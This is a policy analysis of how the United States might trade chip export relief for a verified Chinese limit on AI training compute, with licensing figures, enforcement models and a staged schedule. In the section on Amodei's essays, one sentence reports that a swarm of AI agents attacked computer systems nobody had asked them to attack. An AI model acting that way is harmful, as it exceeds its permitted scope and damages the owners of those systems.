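According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Kessler pressed staff to approve sales faster. Beijing moved more slowly, first restricting purchases and then, in July 2026, preparing to let selected companies buy limited numbers if they could explain why a Chinese chip would be inadequate (Feng, *Game-changer?*, 2026). Officials reportedly wanted companies to use the H200s for training and to favor Chinese processors for running finished models. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent received the first deliveries that summer.

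| Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies | Number |
|---|---|
| Requested, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| Approved by Washington in the same period | 879,000 |
| H200s Beijing might allow in, as reported in July 2026 | Under 200,000 |
| H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| H200s received by each of several large internet companies | About 10,000 |

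The first two figures come from licence records that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) adds that some of Nvidia's applications relied on companies that may be fronts for smuggling.

The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports $2.4 billion of licensed sales, which would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips at $25,000 to $30,000 each. If Nvidia had sold 600,000 for that money, each would have cost $4,000, which is not believable. Most of the stock could not have arrived much earlier either, because Nvidia had exported very few H200s by mid-July. Either Nvidia's figure leaves out many of the chips, or the Hong Kong estimate, which came from two unnamed people, is much too high. In both cases,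 probably only tens of thousands of licensed H200s are running in mainland China.

China gave very little in return. The H20 reversal was part of a truce that also covered rare earths, so Washington may have received something for it, but nothing related to AI. For the H200, Washington seems to have received only the tariff, which companies pay. Trump had already secured a trade truce from President Xi Jinping in October 2025 without offering chips, and Phillips-Robins saw "little strategic logic" in handing them over six weeks later. When the two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed AI safety but signed nothing. The US trade representative said afterwards that chip controls had not come up, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

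### Washington never asked for a limit

China's failure to limit compute in return for chip relief is weak evidence about how it would respond to a real offer, because Washington never asked it to. Washington attached a price to the H200 decision instead of the invitation to reciprocate that Osgood recommended, and Kessler justified the decision by its benefits to the "American technology ecosystem".

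The record is more informative about China's dependence on American chips. China accepted the H200 for training, where its own chips were weakest, and tried to reserve the rest of the market for domestic suppliers. Roy notes in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026) that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, complained that China was "rejecting" the chip and outsmarting the American strategy. This division complicates a compute deal. A limit would most likely restrict large training runs, so extra training chips would increase what China gives up by accepting one.

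Chinese companies still want to buy from Nvidia. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million units of a less powerful graphics card that US rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price. So the dependence argument may hold for developers but not for their government, which can overrule them.

Beijing also had good reason to doubt that the supply of American chips would last. Within 20 months, the supply had stopped, resumed, expanded to a better model and stopped again. China might have accepted more chips if it had expected them to keep coming. The record doesn't show how much of China's caution came from this doubt and how much from its wish for self-reliance.

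### How much relief can go first

The model of keeping or breaking a deal gives a rough ceiling. Suppose that a share a of all the relief reaches China as hardware before it accepts any limit, and that Washington can't take this share back. If a share r′ of the remaining relief is revocable, the revocable share of the whole is r = (1 − a)r′. The earlier example needed an r of at least 0.49, so

a ≤ 1 − 0.49/r′.

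| How the remaining relief arrives | r′ | Most that can go first |
|---|---|---|
| Rented compute, if fully revocable | 1 | 51 per cent |
| Steady sales, with chips losing half their value every two years | 0.64 | 23 per cent |
| Steady sales, with chips losing half their value every four years | 0.47 | Nothing |

China's decision to sign is separate from its decision to comply. In the example, China loses 40 through restraint and gains 100 from all the relief, so it gains from signing as long as at least 40 is still to come. Washington could therefore hand over 55 per cent of the relief as hardware and reach an agreement that China was glad to sign, even though China would do better by breaking it.

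These ceilings are probably too high, because early chips would make restraint a bigger sacrifice and access to rented compute cannot be fully revoked. But chips lose value as they age, so a modest first delivery does less lasting damage than the formula implies.

Washington has no practical way to recall hardware such as the H200s in Hong Kong, however many there are, and Beijing can let those chips into the mainland whenever it likes. In a future negotiation they would count as relief already given. The oil that North Korea received early was less of a problem, because power stations burned each cargo and Washington could stop the next one.

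Granting chip relief first can also weaken controls that Washington cannot restore alone. Phillips-Robins points out that the United States has spent years persuading Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan to accept losses to support its restrictions. If it sells China advanced chips itself, those governments may ask why they should continue. Rebuilding their support could take years, even though Washington can cancel a US licence in a day.

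### A small first step that expires

The best reply to these objections is that the first step need not be large or permanent. Phillips-Robins notes that the Commerce Department can set the number of chips in each licence and its expiry date, and can revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". He cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China would buy more than 2 million chips in a year without restrictions. That would cut the American lead in installed AI compute from more than tenfold to between 1.2 and 5 times. Selling China a couple of hundred thousand chips would leave the United States well ahead.

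Renting out compute would be a better first step than even a small shipment of chips. The November 2026 rule requires licences for large rentals to Chinese companies, so Washington has a specific restriction it could relax. For example, it could let a few named companies rent 10,000 chips for six months. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, those chips could perform about 6 × 10^25 operations, or 6 per cent of the highest proposed limit on a single training run. The companies would keep whatever they trained, but Washington would give up nothing more once the licence ran out.

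Beijing could read early chip relief as good faith or as weakness, depending largely on how Washington offered it. The H20 reversal is an example of what to avoid, because it came while China was withholding rare earths and so suggested that pressure worked. Relief offered when China was not threatening anything would be harder to mistake for surrender.

Washington should also not charge for chip relief, because profiting from a concession does not show that it is willing to give anything up. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, warned that the 15 per cent share signalled to Beijing that American security principles were "negotiable for the right fee".

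The offer should include a modest request, announced at the same time, such as asking China to declare the chips in one large data centre and let inspectors count them. The count would reveal little of military value, but Beijing would have no reason to allow an inspection if it rejected limits altogether. If no answer came by the expiry date, Washington would have to let the licence lapse, because renewing it anyway would teach Beijing to wait.

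Washington may already have weakened another possible opening offer, the amnesty for smuggled chips. At a July 2026 hearing, Representative Bill Huizenga objected to Commerce Department guidance that he said let Chinese companies keep advanced Nvidia chips obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler replied that companies without a licence should report the violation themselves, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

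The United States would also spoil the gesture by promising more than it delivers. In May 2025 Trump announced sales of millions of Nvidia processors to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Six months later the Commerce Department had approved only 35,000 of the latest chips, reportedly in part because Lutnick was waiting for the Emirates to make promised investments. Partners that want American protection may tolerate such delays, but China would probably take them as proof that American promises are unreliable.

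Beijing might still turn down rented compute because it wants chips on its own soil, or none at all. Its decision to admit some H200s to relieve a shortage of training compute suggests the offer would have some appeal. If China refused, Washington would lose almost nothing and would learn that rentals were not worth much as a reward in a larger deal.

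## Chip relief only after limits are verified

Under the opposite order, Washington would keep its chip controls until China had accepted a compute limit and inspectors had confirmed that the limit was working. China would receive no chips before inspectors arrived, so in the model of keeping or breaking a deal this order does well on both the revocable share, r, and the response lag, L, but it is much harder to see why China would agree to it.

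### The case for holding relief back

Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for the American AI developer Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap with the United States. If that is right, Washington should not trade such access for a promise. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argued that the United States had received little in return for the H200 decision.

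During the Beijing summit in May 2026, Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. If he is right, selling China the means to catch up would weaken its reason to negotiate.

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests another motive for China to negotiate. The Chinese Communist Party probably thinks it has its own AI companies under control, and worries more that an American company will rush out a model that nobody can control. If so, China has a reason to talk whether or not it gets chips, and Washington may not need to offer much for the first stages of a deal.

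### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI developers to slow down and Washington to keep its chip controls. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down that September. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and a swarm of AI agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The essay proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

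- Outside evaluators would work inside each leading AI company.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also urged Washington to refuse China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and remote access. His reason, in a passage quoted by Shultz (2026) in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, is that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead".

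So if American companies are a year ahead, they can spend up to a year on safety, and chip sales that cut the lead by four months leave four months less for that work. If China had accepted a verified limit, its projects would no longer be "unpaced", and American companies could slow down by more than their lead. Anyone who accepts Amodei's argument therefore has a strong reason to want such a limit, and perhaps to offer something in exchange for it.

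The essays do not clearly offer that trade. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) summarised the third step as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". That could mean keeping the controls until China accepts limits, or keeping them regardless. Most of the second essay concerns American legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also supports three bills (MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security) and thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

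Amodei has been blunter outside the essays. In a January interview with Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026), he compared the H200 sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

Critics have attributed more to him than he wrote. Shultz accuses him of "begging for an AI Cold War", although the plan includes coordination with China. China's commerce ministry called the first essay "further proof" that the United States wants technological hegemony, although a company executive wrote it, not the US government. Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, made the fairer point that Anthropic competes with Chinese AI models. Anthropic's commercial interest in the controls is the opposite of Nvidia's, which is a reason to discount both companies' arguments.

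*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) raises a more serious problem with protecting the lead. A very large American advantage could make China think its chance to act is running out. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by the research group FP Analytics that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if they thought US companies were close to human-level AI. This is the preventive motive that Fearon and Powell describe, and no order of steps removes it if China expects to keep falling further behind under the deal.

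### Permanent second place

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, October 2026) argues that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and concludes that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

The first claim is a problem for anyone who wants the deal to preserve the American lead. It is also a problem for the more generous proposal in AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, which would match the quality of exported chips to China's own and cap their number so that the United States keeps a fixed advantage in compute. China would get more than it does under strict controls, but without an end date it would still be agreeing to stay behind. A temporary ceiling, with a date for reviewing the gap, seems easier for China to accept.

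Threatening new restrictions has an advantage over promising relief, because a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out and gives China no hardware. If T is the damage throttling would do to China each period, China does better by keeping the deal when d ≤ T·δ^L. The chips China already holds don't make this condition harder to meet unless they also reduce the damage from throttling.

The threat works only if China believes that accepting the limit would prevent the restrictions. China may have the same kind of doubt that Libya had before 2003. Washington must also be willing to accept the harm it would suffer from carrying out the threat, some of which China can inflict.

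Six weeks after Goldstein and Salib's article appeared, Washington tightened its controls on rented compute without publicly asking for a limit in return. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that nearly a third of China's advanced compute would have come from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. Washington can no longer threaten restrictions that are already in force, but it can offer to lift them as relief. Part of the threat remains because some existing data centres have until February to obtain licences and nobody yet knows how strictly the US government will enforce the rule.

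### What Beijing has asked for

Chinese officials see the controls as an attempt to hold their country back. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, collected responses to Amodei's first essay from three Chinese researchers. One of them, Xiang Ligang, objected that Amodei wants to slow China down and widen the American lead, even though he accepts that pacing AI will eventually require China's cooperation. If Washington insists on limits first and promises only to consider relief afterwards, it will invite the same objection.

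Around the start of September, China's state broadcaster CCTV published two principles for AI talks with the United States. The Center for American Progress reports that many observers took them as China's conditions.

The first was to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". Beijing would presumably classify the chip controls as competition. It might classify a broad compute limit the same way, because that would also restrict ordinary commercial AI. China had proposed joint testing, and possibly regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm. A limit on the largest training runs would be closer to that proposal than a ceiling on all the chips in the country. Negotiators would still have to explain why they were counting compute when the danger came from what a model could do.

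The second principle was that American rules must bind American companies. CCTV asked why China should restrict models and disclose risks before the United States investigates its own developers and requires them to undergo outside audits. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has already met most of this demand. The government has restricted the release of several American models, and an Illinois law will require independent audits from January 2028.

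That answer does not apply to compute. China cannot learn from outside audits whether American developers would accept a ceiling, and a deal that limited only Chinese training runs would fail the second test. Amodei's proposed speed limit would help if Congress adopted it, because Washington could then ask China to match a restriction American companies already faced. So far, each government has used the other as a reason to wait. On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

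### The talks of September and November 2026

President Xi visited Washington later that month. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The White House did not specify which incidents would qualify or what each government would have to tell the other. Amodei welcomes the channel in his second essay.

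If inspectors found an unexplained cluster under a compute deal, such a channel would give the governments a quick way to ask about it before either one retaliated. But a hotline doesn't give anyone access to a data centre, and China didn't give up any computing power by agreeing to it.

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American chip rule took effect. The hour of talks was friendly but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Trump said afterwards that the two countries needed some joint guardrails for AI but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

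The two governments did not announce a compute limit at either meeting, or a deal to exchange chips for one. They have so far agreed more easily on trade. At earlier meetings in 2026, they agreed on a $30 billion framework for reducing tariffs and extended the trade truce to 10 January 2027.

### How far Libya is a guide

Libya's disarmament is the usual precedent for putting relief last, but Libya needed American oil technology and had little to give up. China has its own chip industry, and when Washington approved sales of the H200 chip to China, Beijing rationed them. China does not need sanctions relief as badly as Libya did, so it is under less pressure to accept a limit.

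China can also retaliate. In December 2024 it responded to wider American chip controls by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for products ranging from chips to military equipment. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium. It suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of the trade truce. On 24 November 2026, three days before the suspension was due to expire, China extended the suspension in line with the rest of the truce.

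China's commerce ministry had said the previous week that the new chip rules violated the two leaders' understandings, and had warned of countermeasures. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" in case Washington goes further. Cutting off minerals would encourage American buyers to find other suppliers, so repeated cutoffs would probably weaken China's leverage.

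Minerals affect the order of a chip deal in another way, because China can use them to obtain the relief that Washington wants to exchange for compute limits. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) describes such a swap in October 2025. The United States suspended a rule that extended its export controls to unlisted subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China paused its new restrictions on rare earths. The National Interest also linked the H200 decision to fear of trade disruption. If Washington keeps granting relief in exchange for minerals, it will have less to offer for a compute limit, and China will have less reason to accept one.

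However, China's control over minerals also makes it safer for China to go first. Libya could do little about late or missing rewards once the United States had taken its centrifuges. If China accepted a limit and the promised chips never came, it could lift the limit and resume the mineral ban. Libya is also a weak precedent for withholding all relief until limits are verified, since it received some relief while teams were still removing equipment.

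### A ceiling instead of an arsenal

Supporters of putting relief last can reply that China would give up much less than Libya did. It would keep its chips, its factories and the models it had already trained, and accept only a ceiling on some uses. Its security would still rest on its armed forces and nuclear weapons, so Gaddafi's fate is a poor guide to what China would risk. This reply is weaker if compute will soon decide military power, because then even a temporary ceiling could be dangerous for China.

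An extension of the earlier model shows how much easier it is to wait for relief when the restraint is reversible. Suppose China restrains itself for W quarters before any relief arrives, and thinks the relief will then come with probability p. If it doesn't come, China lifts the ceiling. Signing is at least as good as refusing when

p ≥ d(1 − δ^W)/[(v − d)δ^W].

If China had instead destroyed capacity it could never rebuild, it would lose d whether or not the relief came, and the condition would be p ≥ d/(v·δ^W). With v = 100, d = 40 and δ = 0.95, as before, China would need at least the following confidence that Washington would grant the relief.

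| Wait before relief | With a ceiling China can lift | With capacity China cannot rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15 per cent | 49 per cent |
| 2 years | 34 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 3 years | 57 per cent | 74 per cent |
| 4 years | 85 per cent | 91 per cent |

If the ceiling is reversible and the wait for chip relief is one year, China could sign even if it thought Washington would probably break its word. Most of that advantage is gone after three or four years of restraint without relief. The right-hand column somewhat overstates the risk of destroying chips, since China could eventually replace them.

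These figures assume that China gets nothing if it refuses. But China has reason to hope for more, because Washington eased the controls twice in 2025 and 2026 without asking for a limit in return. Suppose China expected free relief worth 20 a quarter if it refused, and that by accepting it would lose this relief during the trial year but could return to it if the deal failed. The confidence it needed to accept a one-year wait would then rise from 15 to 34 per cent.

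Withholding relief therefore works only if China expects Washington to keep withholding it, and recent events give it reason to doubt this. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November but soon returned after Trump lobbied the company to take him back. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told The Straits Times that this was "a huge victory" for the Chinese because it showed that Trump believes in technology exports to China. A Chinese official who shares that view would see little reason to accept a compute limit in exchange for chips.

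### What waiting costs

Washington's leverage will shrink if Chinese chip production grows quickly. American chips will add less to what China already has, which lowers v, and a ceiling will leave more Chinese chips idle, which raises d. Suppose v falls by 10 per cent a year and d rises by 10 per cent, with a response lag of four quarters. If the relief consists of steady chip sales with a revocable share of 0.64, the condition for keeping the deal fails after about 16 months. If it consists of fully revocable rented compute, the condition holds for about three and a half years. The rates are invented, but the example illustrates how a deal that is sound today could become unenforceable while the two governments argue over inspections.

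How fast production will grow is uncertain, and forecasts about Chinese technology have been wrong before. In April 2025 the head of ASML said China would need "many, many years" to develop extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. That December, according to Brussels Report, Reuters revealed that Chinese scientists had built a prototype in Shenzhen. A prototype is still a long way from a factory mass-producing AI chips.

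Waiting could even help Washington if Chinese chip factories do badly. Rhodium projects that, under strict controls, the American lead will widen by 2030 if Chinese output grows slowly and shrink if it grows fast. Even Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, warns that the opportunity to lock in an American lead may not last long. That is a reason to tighten controls quickly, but equally a reason to trade relief while China still wants it.

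The length of the wait also depends on what "verified" means. Libya could finish handing over its centrifuges, but China would have to keep observing a compute limit for as long as the deal lasted, so no inspection could show that it had finished complying. The two sides would have to agree on how much evidence was enough to release the chips. If Washington insisted on technical proof of what every declared cluster was computing, it could wait years for tools that researchers are still developing. A test based on a checked declaration and regular site visits would reveal less, but China might pass it within a year.

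## Chip relief in step with limits: a worked schedule

Washington has little left to withdraw if it grants all its relief before China accepts a compute limit, but China has little reason to begin if Washington withholds all relief until inspectors are satisfied. The illustrative schedule below therefore splits the exchange into four stages. Its numbers are invented, and neither government has proposed it.

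### Four stages

| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry condition | Both governments agree to start | Inspection rules signed, declarations exchanged | Declared sites counted; American developers under the same ceiling | 18 months of compliance |
| China | Declares its data centres and chips | Admits inspectors to declared sites | Keeps training runs below the ceiling | Keeps to the ceiling as it falls |
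| United States | Declares its own; grants no relief | Licenses a small amount of rented compute | Doubles the rentals and licenses a fixed number of chips each quarter | Licenses more chips |
| Who certifies | Both governments | Joint panel | Joint panel; auditors count deliveries | Joint panel; auditors count deliveries |
| Deadline | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 30 | Renewal every two years |
| If China breaches | Stage 1 does not start | Rentals stop, beginning with the company concerned | Relief falls by more than the size of the breach | Back to Stage 2 relief, then none |
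| If the US breaches | Stage 1 does not start | New visits pause; cameras stay on | China loosens the ceiling; inspectors stay | Back to the Stage 2 burden, then no ceiling |

Stage 0 could use the AI dialogue that the two governments announced in September 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends using that dialogue to prepare verification measures. Both governments would declare what they hold, because Beijing objects to rules that bind only Chinese companies.

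Outside estimates would provide a rough check on China's declaration. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million leading AI chips to China without tracing them to particular companies, so China would need to explain a much lower total. The declaration would also help settle old disagreements, such as how many AI chips Huawei could make in 2025. The Trump administration estimated 200,000, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000, according to AI Frontiers' article on chip sales.

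The joint panel would have equal numbers of American and Chinese inspectors and a chair whom both governments chose in Stage 0. It would certify facts on an agreed list, such as the number of chips at a site. Avellar and Grunewald write that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the exporters, or accredited auditors could verify American chip exports. Beijing is unlikely to accept the bureau or an exporter such as Nvidia as the judge of whether Washington had delivered, so auditors approved by both governments would count the deliveries.

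If the panel deadlocked, both sides would stay at the current stage for 90 days and then drop back one stage. A government that blocked a finding would therefore also lose something.

Inspections come before chip sales so that there is already a way to check how buyers use the chips. Export controls assume that someone can do this, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the controls don't provide such a check. By Stage 2 the panel would have been visiting the declared data centres for six months.

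The Stage 2 ceiling, the highest of the proposed limits, would ban training runs above 10^27 operations, including those by American developers. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project writes scenarios about AI, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. The sums below leave out what the United States would lose, and what China would gain, from the ceiling on American developers.

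### Testing each stage

We can use the model of keeping or breaking a deal to test each stage as if it were the last. China does better by complying when its burden, d, is no greater than r·v·δ^L. We use the units of the earlier example, in which full relief is worth 100 a quarter to China and the burden of restraint is 40, and the same discount factor of 0.95 a quarter.

Rented compute has a revocable share of 0.9 rather than 1 because customers keep the models they train. Chips have a share of 0.47, cautiously assuming that they take four years to lose half their relative value. The burden rises in Stage 3 because China would have more chips that it could not use for the largest runs.

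| Stage | Relief, v | Burden, d | r | Lag, L | r·v·δ^L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 rented | 5 | 0.90 | 2 | 12 | keep |
| 2, mostly chips | 15 rented, 45 chips | 30 | 0.58 | 4 | 28 | breach |
| 2, half rented | 30 rented, 30 chips | 30 | 0.69 | 4 | 33 | keep |
| 3 | 30 rented, 70 chips | 40 | 0.60 | 4 | 49 | keep |

Stage 2 fails if most of the relief comes as chip sales, even though the relief is worth twice the burden. Washington can fix this by replacing 15 units of chip sales with rentals, which keeps the total at 60 but gives China more to lose.

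The governments could instead make the stage smaller by choosing a looser ceiling that costs China 28 or less. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, gives a reason to prefer modest demands. Drawing on the political scientist William Norris, it argues that economic pressure works only when the target can bear the concession.

Selling more chips is a less reliable fix. Each extra unit of chip relief adds only 0.38 to the right-hand side, so it helps only if the new chips raise China's burden by less than 0.38.

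The United States also needs a reason to continue. Suppose it loses 4, 25 and 40 a quarter from relief in Stages 1, 2 and 3, and gains 10, 50 and 50 from China's cooperation. In Stage 1 China could end the visits but could not take back what inspectors had already learned, so q is about 0.5, and Washington would continue if its loss were no more than 5. In the later stages China could undo everything within a quarter, which raises the limit to 47.5. The loss is below the limit in all three stages, but by Stage 3 Washington has little room to widen supply further.

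### What each side could lose

The next table gives each government's running total at the worst moment of each stage. China's worst moment comes when it has started its part and Washington stops all relief. The United States' comes when China begins cheating as the new relief starts and the response takes the full lag. The table counts each quarter's chip deliveries at their value over the chips' whole working life.

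| Stage | China's total | US total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −4 |
| 1 | −9 | −2 |
| 2 | −29 | −42 |
| 3 | +96 | +23 |

Each government loses 2 a quarter in Stage 0 from preparing the declarations. In Stage 1, China bears two quarters of inspections but has only one quarter of rentals, which leaves it at +1. If Washington then cut off everything as the ceiling took effect, China would bear a burden of 30 for one quarter before lifting the ceiling, and would end at −29.

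The United States would be at +58 when chip sales began, after three months of a working ceiling. If China cheated from that day, Washington would provide four quarters of relief, at 25 each, before responding, and would end at −42.

The start of Stage 2 is therefore the most dangerous point for both governments. By Stage 3, each has gained enough from the earlier exchanges to come out ahead even if the other betrays it. Washington could reduce its possible loss by raising chip sales gradually during the first year of Stage 2, following Watson's advice to start small, but China would then wait longer for most of its relief.

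### Late delivery

KEDO's oil often arrived months late, and licensed chips have been slow to reach China. Stage 2 would survive some shortfall, since China would still do better by complying if 70 per cent of the chips arrived. If only a quarter arrived, the right-hand side would fall to 25, below the burden of 30.

The schedule should therefore count chips when they reach an agreed port, rather than when Washington licenses them. Chinese import restrictions would then not count as an American default. If deliveries stayed below 70 per cent for two quarters, Washington would have to provide extra rented compute. In this example, seven units would cover the shortfall. If Washington failed to provide it, China could raise the ceiling until its burden matched the relief.

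This clause would make Washington responsible for a private company's decisions, such as Nvidia's halt to shipments in November 2026. To insure against another halt, Washington would have to reserve rental capacity and pay for it even when nobody used it.

### An undeclared facility

During both freezes, North Korea developed uranium enrichment at sites that inspectors were not watching. If the penalty is a complete cut in relief, Stage 2 holds with a response lag of up to six quarters. But a hidden cluster might recover only part of what China gives up. If it recovered 10 of the 30, the threat of a complete cut would deter cheating with a lag of up to 27 quarters.

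A complete cut would also end the inspections at declared sites, much as stopping the oil in 2002 ended the plutonium freeze. A penalty proportional to the breach would be easier to carry out, but it would bring the limit back to six quarters. Removing two-thirds of the relief for a breach worth one-third of the burden would deter the breach for up to 19 quarters and leave China some reason to keep the inspectors.

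The inspection rules should also let each government request a few visits a year to undeclared sites, with access within ten days. Refusing a visit should count as a breach. The amnesty for smuggled chips would run until the end of Stage 0.

The drawback is that both countries would have to give inspectors access to sensitive places. American officials would have to let Chinese inspectors into some sites that had nothing to do with AI, because some of China's suspicions would be wrong.

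### A penalty from outside the deal

In 2005 the US Treasury's action against a bank in Macau stalled the nuclear talks for over a year. An action by one US agency could easily stall talks on chips too. The Commerce Department announced its November curbs on rented compute while President Trump was on his way to meet President Xi, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that the administration was divided over how to regulate these sales.

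If a rule like that cut off the rentals during Stage 2, the right-hand side would fall from 33 to 11, and China would have a strong reason to break the ceiling. This is a drawback of repairing Stage 2 with rented compute, because relief that is easy to withdraw as a punishment is also easy for an agency to withdraw for an unrelated reason.

The governments could attach to the deal a list of actions that count as breaches, including new chip controls and blacklisting companies that receive relief. One American official would have to clear such actions and give China 60 days' notice. In an emergency, Washington could act immediately but would have to provide substitute relief within a quarter.

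Agencies would lose some freedom to act quickly, and companies might use the notice period to hide evidence. The clause should therefore exclude smuggling prosecutions. An executive agreement could not stop Congress from passing a new law, so China would still bear that risk.

### Inspection rules left unwritten

The 2007 plan for North Korea required a complete declaration but did not specify how to check it. If a dispute over a similar omission added a year to the response lag in Stage 2, the right-hand side would fall to 27, and China would do better by cheating.

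Stage 1 would therefore start only after both governments had signed rules on who may visit, what inspectors may measure, which records they may copy and how they report a disagreement. The signed text should also state that nothing outside it is binding, because the 2008 talks broke down partly over an oral promise.

Writing everything down first could take longer than six months, and China would receive nothing in the meantime. Negotiators should start with methods inspectors can already use, such as site visits and staff interviews. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment calls the science of verification "nascent" in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), so more technical checks could come later, on a date set in the agreement.

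### Rewards that disappoint

Libya had already given up its nuclear equipment when it complained that the promised rewards had not come. China would be in a stronger position, because it could lift the ceiling. But the relief might still be worth less than expected. In Stage 3, the test fails if the relief loses more than 18 per cent of its value.

A drop of that size is quite possible. Tang and Tran note in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) that the H200 sales do not appear to be changing China's drive to build its own chips. Trivium China judged in May, in *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026), that Beijing no longer saw easier chip controls as a top priority.

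An annual review could let China exchange one form of relief for another that was no worse for the United States. If Washington failed to deliver the agreed quantities, China could return to the lighter obligations of Stage 2. China should not have that right merely because the relief was less valuable than it had hoped, since only China knows what the relief is worth to it and could always say it was dissatisfied.

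The clause would leave Washington less certain of the ceiling, and China would probably ask for the relief that is hardest to withdraw. The review should therefore exclude chipmaking equipment.

### How published proposals order the steps

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. The paper also describes one possible route to the treaty. It begins much like Stage 0, with a joint declaration by the two presidents, limited disclosure of chips and research on verification. The treaty itself would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and allow no more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside monitored facilities.

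Scher and colleagues propose offering access to AI infrastructure mainly to attract other countries, and expect the United States and China to join out of fear of superintelligence. This avoids chip relief that would increase China's gain from cheating, but they acknowledge that it requires both governments to be far more worried than they were in 2025.

They also treat withdrawal differently from this schedule. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. A country that had decided to leave would have little reason to comply, so they suggest optional safeguards, such as switches that let each government permanently shut down the other's clusters.

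The AI Futures Project builds its plan around such safeguards. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, explains that each side could destroy compute the other had added since the deal. This could be made possible by kill switches or by putting the new data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Either method would make even owned chips revocable, though Beijing would probably refuse a foreign kill switch.

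The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan gives the two countries almost no procedure for settling disputes short of destroying each other's compute. One of the plan's creators replied that even a loosely structured deal would be significantly better than none. The critic has the stronger case here, because governments in the North Korean talks often disagreed over matters too small to justify ending the whole agreement. The schedule's partial penalties are meant for such disputes.

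Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* adds that monitoring cannot give a government a reason to stay in a deal as technology and leaders change. Granting chip relief each quarter in return for restraint provides one such reason, but the governments must still trust the inspectors and the panel's chair.

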